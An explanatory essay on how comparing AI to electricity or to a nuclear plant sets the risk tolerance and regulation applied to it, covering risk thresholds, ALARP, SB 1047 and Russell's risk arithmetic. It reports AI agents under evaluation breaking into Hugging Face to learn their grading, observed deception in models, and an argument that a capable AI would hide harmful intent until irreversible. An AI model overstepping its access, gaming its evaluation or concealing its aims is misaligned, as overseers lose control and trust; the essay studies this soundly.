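# Electricity or Nuclear Plant: How the Choice of Comparison Sets the Risk Tolerance for AI

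## Two comparisons for AI and the safety standards they imply

People who argue about how much risk to accept from artificial intelligence (AI) often base their answer on a comparison with an older technology. In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told representatives of the G20 economies that a country refusing AI would make about the same mistake as a country refusing electricity a century ago, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). In October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, called on AI companies to work as nuclear plants do, with redundant safeguards and slow planning. Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presented this as a call for regulation.

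The two comparisons imply very different safety rules. In the usual account, electricity spread through homes and factories without anyone first deciding how many deaths would be too many, and people often say the same of software and the internet. The operator of a reactor or a large chemical works, as usually described, must persuade a regulator before starting up that a serious accident is very unlikely. Someone who thinks of AI as the new electricity may therefore see a demand for advance proof of safety as a way of stopping progress, while someone who thinks of it as a reactor may find it reckless to release a model and repair faults as they appear.

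### How people borrow a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society, regulator or company will accept from an activity, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Anyone who goes ahead with a dangerous activity has a risk tolerance, even if they never state it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company necessarily accepts some risk when it decides to release a model. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood of a given harm, above which the activity may not proceed. Some standards documents use the two terms interchangeably, which hides the common case of a company that has a tolerance but has never written down a threshold.

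AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds as a substitute for estimates of harm. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Testers can measure what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will hurt.

Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials set their risk limits. Some regulators examined the risks that people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few weighed costs against benefits from scratch. Most appear to have copied a limit from another industry or country. The US nuclear regulator also used a comparison when it set its safety goals in 1983, looking at the risk that society accepted from coal, the competing way of generating electricity.

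To borrow a safety standard, someone chooses a reference class (the past cases against which to judge the new one), identifies the standard those cases had to meet, and applies it to the new case. Maritime regulators, for example, chose aviation as their reference class because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They identified how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it causes, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships.

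Each step involves a judgement that could have gone differently, and the third is awkward for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, because fundamental scientific advances may never appear in a company's accounts. The units are also hard to carry over. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, so anyone adapting them to AI has to decide whether the equivalent is a training run, a released model, or a year of one company's business.

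Most of the argument is about which class a new technology belongs to, because nothing in the technology itself dictates the answer. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) places AI in three classes at once. AI resembles nuclear technology in its irreversible worst outcomes, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and personal computers, the internet and mobile phones in the way it reaches ordinary users. Makrehchi draws safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), outside audits and export controls from the nuclear comparison, and retraining, competition policy and open standards from the industrial one. He regards these measures as compatible, with established tools for most uses and a stricter set for extreme ones. That seems right as a description, but a regulator assessing a particular model still has to decide which set of tools applies to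 it.

### General-purpose technologies and hazardous installations

The electricity comparison rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. They said such a technology has three features. Industries across the economy use it, as factories, hospitals and households all use electric motors. It keeps improving. It also prompts further inventions in the industries that use it, and these raise demand for the technology itself. Cheap electric power made the domestic refrigerator worth designing, for example, and refrigerators increased demand for electricity. The maker of such a technology cannot list everything people will do with it, which is what matters for safety.

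A hazardous installation is a site, such as a reactor or a chemical works, where one accident could kill many people outside it. It has an operator, a fixed location and a boundary. Engineers can describe its worst accidents and estimate, with varying confidence, how often they would happen.

Rules for either kind of thing can be ex ante or ex post. An ex ante rule sets a requirement for starting an activity, such as obtaining a licence or demonstrating safety. An ex post rule attaches a consequence to harm after it happens, such as a lawsuit or a product recall. Ex post rules also influence conduct beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. That influence is weaker when the damages could exceed the company's assets or when nobody could trace the harm to its cause.

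Regulators of hazardous installations measure the risk to life in two ways. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular exposed person. For someone who lives beside a chemical plant, it might be one in 100,000. Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people, for example the chance that the same plant releases a gas cloud that kills 100 or more.

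Two sites can pose the same individual risk but different societal risks. Suppose 1,000 people live around each of two chemical works, and each person faces an individual risk of death of one in 100,000 a year. Expected deaths at each works are 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. The first works has only small accidents that kill one neighbour at a time, while the second can have only an explosion that kills all 1,000, with a yearly chance of one in 100,000. The societal risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people is therefore zero at the first works and one in 100,000 a year at the second.

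Household electricity kills mostly a few people at a time, through shocks and house fires, while people fear reactors because of the single large accident. Comparing total deaths therefore cannot show which technology AI resembles. Treating AI like a hazardous installation does not determine the safety standard either. Many regulators use the same limit for individual risk, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths varies by a factor of about 100,000 across industries and jurisdictions.

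Many regulators add a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which grew out of the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An operator must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The duty typically applies between two risk thresholds. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold, however expensive it would be to make it safer, and the operator need do nothing more if the risk is below the lower one.

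The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits. If a new valve would prevent harm worth £10,000 but cost £15,000, the plain comparison would reject it, whereas ALARP would probably require it. At £1 million, the valve would fail both tests. Critics complain that the duty is vague, and the formula itself does not set the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

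### Three questions that the comparisons run together

Someone who compares AI to electricity or a nuclear reactor usually answers three questions at once, and it helps to consider them separately.

A standard for acceptable risk may be a number, a duty such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or a judgement that the benefits are worth the accidents. A society can reasonably accept more risk from a technology that offers greater benefits.

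How strict a safety limit is does not determine who must show that it is met, or when. Governments require drivers to pass a test before they drive alone, which is an ex ante rule, but tolerate a great many road deaths. A baker can usually sell a new loaf without getting the recipe approved, even though the law tolerates almost no cases of customers being poisoned.

People can also use nuclear power as a model for AI without resting their case on a nuclear-style licence. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations wants AI companies to set up a similar body. US reactor companies founded the institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and experts from each company inspected the others' plants. The proposal concerns who does the checking,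 and it would fit a high risk tolerance as well as a low one. Robinson, who also uses the nuclear comparison, wants to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", as Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him.

The two comparisons differ in what safety limits apply to. Electricity rules apply to power stations, wiring and appliances rather than to electricity as a whole. A nuclear limit applies to a site, and the US regulator calculates individual risk for people within a mile of the plant, but an AI model has no equivalent surrounding area. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because the companies serve users everywhere and a cyberattack can reach any connected system.

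They also address the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or answer for. They call the concern valid but reply that courts face the same difficulty whenever they decide which consequences of an act a person is responsible for. On this view, regulators can specify which effects count. The case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the victim.

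At first sight the two comparisons answer the three questions like this:

| Question | AI as electricity | AI as a nuclear plant or chemical works |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | No figure fixed in advance; society accepts some accidents for the sake of the benefits and reduces them with experience | A stated and very low chance of a serious accident |
| Who must show that the limit is met, and when? | Nobody beforehand; courts and regulators respond after harm (ex post) | The operator, before starting (ex ante) |
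| What does the limit attach to? | Each use | The site, which for AI would mean the model or the company that trains it |

Existing policy divides roughly along these lines. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) find that people who treat AI as a general-purpose technology tend to favour rules for particular applications, while people who treat it as critical infrastructure tend to favour testing before deployment. One of their examples, the European Union's AI Act, combines the two approaches. They trace it to general-purpose-technology thinking because it sorts AI systems by use, but it also imposes safety requirements and conformity assessments at market entry. Its limits therefore depend on how a system is used, as with electricity, but apply before deployment, as with nuclear plants.

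Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take the more radical view that every inherited analogy misleads. They would treat some advanced AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. But even without the analogies, somebody would still have to answer the three questions, and would have no precedent to follow.

### The charge of selective comparison

Critics of either comparison can accuse the people who use it of first deciding how much regulation they wanted and then looking for an older technology that had about that much. Altman himself gave this accusation some support. Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026) reports that he introduced his comparison to electricity by admitting that he was biased and was defending his own business. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, a column in The Citizen, uses the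 same comparison to argue in the opposite direction. It grants that AI probably is the new electricity and concludes that AI needs strict regulation, because electricity comes with circuit breakers, qualified electricians and compliance certificates.

None of this proves the charge. An interested party can still pick the right comparison, even for bad reasons. It would be better evidence if someone changed comparisons when their desired conclusion changed, or cited only the convenient half of an older technology's record. If someone followed a comparison to a conclusion they disliked, that would be evidence against the charge.

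The charge matters because the usual protection against wishful thinking does not cover the choice of reference class. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set their risk limits in advance, so that they cannot argue afterwards that whatever risk they ran was acceptable. But a company that borrows its limit has to choose a reference class first, so wishful thinking can still influence where the limit is set.

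### The points in dispute

People who compare AI to electricity see it as a tool that people can keep under control. They expect its effects to take decades to spread, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Those who prefer the nuclear comparison believe a single failure could be too large or too permanent to correct.

People also dispute whether electricity, software and the internet spread without limits set in advance, and whether nuclear plants and chemical works had to meet the strict numerical standards that people now attribute to them. Anyone who gets this history wrong is applying to AI a standard that the older technology never had.

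The two sides also disagree about where the danger lies. A limit on the developer makes sense if the danger is in the AI model itself. If it comes from how people use the model, the limit belongs with hospitals, banks, weapons laboratories and other users. Someone also has to calculate what a limit like those for reactors would require of an AI company, and establish whether anyone could check that the company had met it. Until these questions are settled and we know which resemblances hold, we can't tell whether someone chose a comparison for good reasons or for convenience, so it is too early to accuse them of choosing selectively.

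## The case for treating AI like electricity, software or the internet

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, is the fullest defence of the electricity comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue against people who treat AI as something like a new species that may soon outgrow human control.

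The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, without assigning it a probability, and it excludes military AI. If they are right, a society can let people use AI before it is proven safe, because there will usually be time to notice harm and respond.

### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people often call "AI progress" into several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, gives an example from legal research, in which a company trains a better language model, someone builds a research tool on it, and then someone has to persuade law firms to use the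 tool.

Each stage has its own speed limit. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now old, but the historian Lee Vinsel still found the pattern of adoption normal, even boring, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk he published in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology.

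People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. With colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer during testing and was no help in practice. The example supports caution, but it also shows that caution doesn't always keep a flawed tool out of use, since doctors were already receiving its false alarms.

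Driverless cars show the same limit on innovation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours to surpass every human player. Engineers improved driverless cars through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Regulators enforce many of these limits. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI. Regulators can also add limits after something goes wrong. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading apparently contributed, they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

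Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. In their view, a sudden advance in a laboratory does not directly endanger anyone, because companies still have to build products and customers have to let those products do something important.

The argument works better for accidents and job losses than for crime, because a hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new system, while a criminal can start using it immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption, and that their optimism about misuse depends on a separate claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

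### Strict rules for particular uses

People who see AI as a normal technology can still tolerate very little risk in particular uses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in many industries, including American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers, have competed by cutting corners on safety because workers and customers bore the cost of accidents. They argue that this competition ends once regulation shifts that cost onto the companies.

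Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they believe safety caused much of the difference in commercial success. Waymo expanded cautiously, disclosed safety information voluntarily and had the best safety results. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, which is largely why it fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber eventually had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive, but in April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to say how that would affect the company.

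Four companies are too few to establish that, and Tesla's unsettled position weakens the pattern. Advance regulation also mattered more in this case than the leading advocates of the electricity comparison suggest when they call its role "small but helpful". Cruise could lose its licence only because it was required to have one before operating. These advocates are praising a system in which companies need permission to put cars on the road. They also approve of aviation regulators, who have held AI to the existing safety standards for aircraft instead of relaxing them to encourage its use.

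Social media went less well, as companies competed to build feeds that held people's attention and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for the difference. It is usually clear when a vehicle has caused a crash, but researchers still dispute which social ills recommendation algorithms cause. Governments had also spent a century developing safety standards for transport. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they want governments to collect evidence early to tell which is which.

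### Why they place defences downstream of the model

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can deter casual wrongdoers but will never be the main defence against misuse, because models often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal passwords or money. The attacker might ask AI to search social media for a company's employees, pick out those who posted personal details, and write each one a persuasive message. A marketing department could make the same requests. The criminal purpose lies in how the attacker combines the results, which happens outside the model. Training the model to refuse to write persuasive emails would mostly obstruct honest users.

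The developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, to help it judge the user's intentions. The authors object that this breaks the basic security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and creates a new store of personal data that thieves could steal. They would rather strengthen defences at the receiving end, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Email providers already filter suspicious messages, browsers block fraudulent websites, and employers train staff to recognise tricks.

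They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they would screen purchases of dangerous materials, and to hacking, where they would find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. If developers stop a model from finding software flaws, the people who repair those flaws can't use it to find them either. But the phishing example suits the argument unusually well, because persuasive emails have many innocent uses and society already has good filters. Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen has fewer innocent uses, and society's defenses against its misuse are weaker.

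### The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's politicians had to choose between regulating models and regulating uses. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

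Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in his newsletter, The Batch, that the bill wrongly regulated a technology rather than its applications. He compared AI to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that no customer will use it to do harm, so Ng wanted the law to regulate applications such as the bomb. The bill's defenders could reply that it covered only the most expensive models and the most serious harms, which are close to the cases where Koessler and colleagues would most readily hold a developer responsible.

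Narayanan and Kapoor say that the bill brought together sceptics of catastrophic AI risk. Some were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of technological progress who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. That complaint rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, the bill's justifications did not persuade people who doubted its unstated premises about AI.

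Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, which was roughly Ng's complaint. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but companies do not need the state's approval to release a model. SB 53 fits the normal technology view fairly well, even though it applies to developers. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, but they make an exception for transparency requirements, and they also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

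### Speculative risks and the asteroid

In the most feared AI disaster, a powerful system pursues a goal its developers did not mean to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk and explain the term with the example of an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers estimated about a 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the asteroid would either hit or miss, so the real chance was 100% or zero. The 2% came from the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further observations settled the question.

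Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment (AI acting against its developers' or users' intentions on a disastrous scale) in this category. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to settle the matter, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

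A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen, because no organisation would give a system that much power before it had proved itself in smaller jobs. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and started stealing them or ignoring traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned.

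That reply depends on a dangerous system misbehaving in the smaller jobs, but some safety researchers fear that a system could behave well under testing and change once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings. The dispute is over whether those examinations will catch a capable deceiver.

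The asteroid is also an imperfect comparison. Its path was fixed before astronomers looked, whereas the danger from AI depends partly on what companies choose to build and how much control they give it. In that respect, the uncertainty about AI is more like the uncertainty about nuclear war. Research could still show that some feared mechanisms are impossible, so the authors want governments to fund it before restricting AI based on probability estimates, which they consider too poorly grounded to guide policy.

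### Resilience over nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion draws on work by the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared four ways of governing a new technology.

| Approach | How it works | Narayanan and Kapoor's view of it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis (ex ante) | Estimate the risk in advance and set restrictions to match | Poor fit, because people can't readily identify the risks before deployment |
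| Precaution (ex ante) | Hold the technology back while serious harm remains possible | Poor fit, for the same reason |
| Liability (ex post) | Make those responsible pay for harm | Better, but causes are hard to prove and the fear of lawsuits may discourage development |
| Resilience (ex post, with preparation beforehand) | Build society's capacity to withstand harm and recover | The best overall approach to catastrophic risk |

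Most of the work of resilience comes before the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor include broad measures, such as supporting a free press and fair labour markets, and more specific ones, such as early warning systems, technical experts in government and better defences for vulnerable computer systems. They argue that these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be.

"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends that governments divide oversight among several regulators and encourage companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI is a normal technology, these measures prevent a few companies or officials from holding too much power, but if someone builds a superintelligent system, they could make it harder to control. The paper acknowledges this risk and advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

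The rival policy is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might require a licence to build a model, ban open-weight releases or restrict exports of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and stopping them would require steadily harsher measures.

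They argue that nonproliferation also creates dangers. If most applications relied on a few models, a single flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. And a society that had relied on few people having access to powerful models would be poorly prepared if someone stole one or found a much cheaper way to train one.

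Compromise between the two policies is difficult because each can worsen the danger that the other addresses. Concentrating AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it increases the risk that those few will abuse their position. The authors therefore favour policies that would do little harm if the authors' own assumptions proved wrong. Most of their resilience measures meet that test, but they acknowledge that promoting open models does not.

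### Derek Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that its effects on employment had so far been slow, but he was much more worried about safety. AI models develop abilities that their makers do not foresee, including some useful for hacking or biological attacks. Thompson thought this set AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies and could justify "extraordinary" regulations to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

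He did not define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan defined it in their May 2026 essay. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal government procedures, such as by an emergency declaration. The more of these criteria it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing law for AI developers that a legislature had debated and passed would meet the first two criteria but not the third.

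A recent American case comes closer to having all three. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The episode supports the worry about unaccountable power, but Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude from it that Congress should create an expert agency with the legal authority to require safety testing.

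Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step and place voluntary testing before release low on their scale, because it can give defenders time to prepare. They worry about where stronger measures would lead. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even ordinary paid access.

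Kapoor and Narayanan also point to earlier alarms about technology. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The federal government also restricted encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals hide their communications. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a case on the other side, in which Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

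Their answer on hacking depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from new tools. For years, automated tools that anyone could download for free have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems and could repair the flaws they found. Language models improve on these tools, and the authors question whether that improvement calls for a new kind of government power.

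Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transitions caused harm. When computer worms were new, attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They expect AI-assisted hacking to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a while. For biological attacks, they stress that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on each of these now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

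This answers Thompson on the dangers he named, but it is a weaker answer to dangers nobody has foreseen. Screening DNA orders, for example, only helps against attackers who need to order DNA. A general capacity to respond and recover would help with surprises too, but only if governments build it, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who do not invest in resilience may be forced into the extraordinary measures that the two oppose.

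### The argument over the word "normal"

Some of the criticism concerns the label "normal". In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk remarked that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. Narayanan agreed that people should take AI seriously and said that his claim was about timing. He argued that AI would transform cognitive work as earlier technologies had transformed mechanical work, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already insisted, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

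Ohm likes the label because it puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike any previous technology. That is reasonable for forecasts, but it doesn't settle who should have to prove what about a particular product. A regulator could doubt every prediction of superintelligence and still require a company to show that its model does not help people make weapons.

Ohm also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience. He wants them to say more about the few investors and companies that stand to gain from AI and will resist any use of it that does not increase their power. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern and list inequality and concentrated power among the main dangers of a normal technology, but Ohm finds their recent proposals mild by comparison.

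In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but does not believe that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Accidents before deployment

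The most damaging evidence against the original essay came from the companies' own tests. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating them, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the companies had not yet released the models involved in that summer's incidents. They argue that the companies' development and testing procedures were dangerously inadequate, and they want policymakers to oversee them.

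The break-in undermines the claim that risk arises mainly at deployment, which is part of the case for regulating only how AI is used. No hospital, bank or other customer had adopted these models, so a rule for customers would not have prevented the break-in.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position in September. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, because its abilities are so uneven.

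They still regard the incidents as mainly a security problem. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though more capable agents will require better methods. They would prioritise extra funding for such controls over further efforts to train models to have the right aims. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how the companies organise themselves to ensure that staff use the available controls. Liability applies after harm occurs, which fits the normal technology view. The organisational standards would apply to developers before anything goes wrong, which brings them closer to the nuclear model than they were in 2025.

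They also argue that the incidents support their belief in gradual change. The public learned of the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and it reacted fiercely. This is some evidence that society gets a warning before a catastrophe. But the record includes only incidents that someone detected, so an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in it.

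## The case for treating AI like a nuclear plant or chemical works

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice most of AI's harms in time to correct them. Supporters of the nuclear comparison doubt this holds for the worst accidents. They accept that societies usually learn from mistakes, but point out that governments don't rely on this where one mistake could kill many people who never agreed to the risk. Governments require companies to get approval before they sell airliners or medicines, or operate reactors. Some heads of AI companies have conceded that their technology could cause a catastrophe, so these supporters want AI companies to face rules at least as strict.

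### Why severity matters

In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an imaginary head of safety at Boeing tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Koessler and colleagues cite the American standard, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, an airliner that flew 100,000 hours in its working life would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of such a failure, a thousandth of the risk in the Boeing example.

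Passengers can refuse to board a plane, but nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, asks what gives companies the right to take that risk without consulting everyone else, as Whitworth (2025) reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Koessler and colleagues include consent among the conditions that can make a risk acceptable. They also note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they expose vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A legislature could accept the risk from AI on its citizens' behalf, but it would first have to decide how much was acceptable. At present, the companies decide that for themselves.

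The severity of the possible harm also makes it harder to rely on punishment afterwards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train it, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He added that laboratories would have to shut if their experiments had become unsafe. Liability could deal with an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim can sue a company that can afford to pay. But Russell also describes disasters short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that brings down global communications, which he thinks could cost trillions of dollars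 and kill thousands or millions of people. No company could pay damages on that scale, and there would be nobody to sue after an extinction.

The normal technology view also relies on early warnings, which Russell gives a reason not to expect. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argues that AI systems have no incentive to cause a limited disaster, because governments might respond by shutting down the AI industry and the systems with it. A system that intended harm would wait until nobody could reverse the result. If he is right, the absence of earlier disasters is poor evidence of safety. But his argument applies only to systems that can plan that far ahead and hide what they are doing. Less capable systems could still blunder in public first, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and give governments a reason to act.

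Russell says a company head, whom he does not name, told him that governments will regulate AI only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this is the best outcome to hope for. As Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell's examples of such a disaster are an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity or halts its banking for weeks. Russell said Chernobyl itself killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars.

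The same executive told Russell that any company that slowed down alone would lose its place to a rival. If so, a cautious company can't protect anyone by lowering its own risk tolerance, because its competitors will carry on. That is a reason for a rule that binds every company, even if the risk is far smaller than Russell thinks.

### Russell's arithmetic

In December 2025 Russell told Whitworth that if society tolerates a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, it should set a stricter limit for extinction, somewhere from one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

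Russell's multiples don't follow from the estimates usually quoted beside them, even if regulators really do hold reactors to one in ten million. Whitworth attributes estimates of 10% to 25% to the heads of AI companies, the highest to Amodei. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives 10 million, and dividing 25% by one in a billion gives 250 million. To get 100,000 to a million, Russell would have to start from a risk of one in a thousand.

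Russell gave a much larger multiple in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI companies were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). That roughly matches a risk of 10% to 50% divided by one in 100 million. He also said that some engineers at the leading companies put the risk at 60% or 70%, which would make the multiple even larger.

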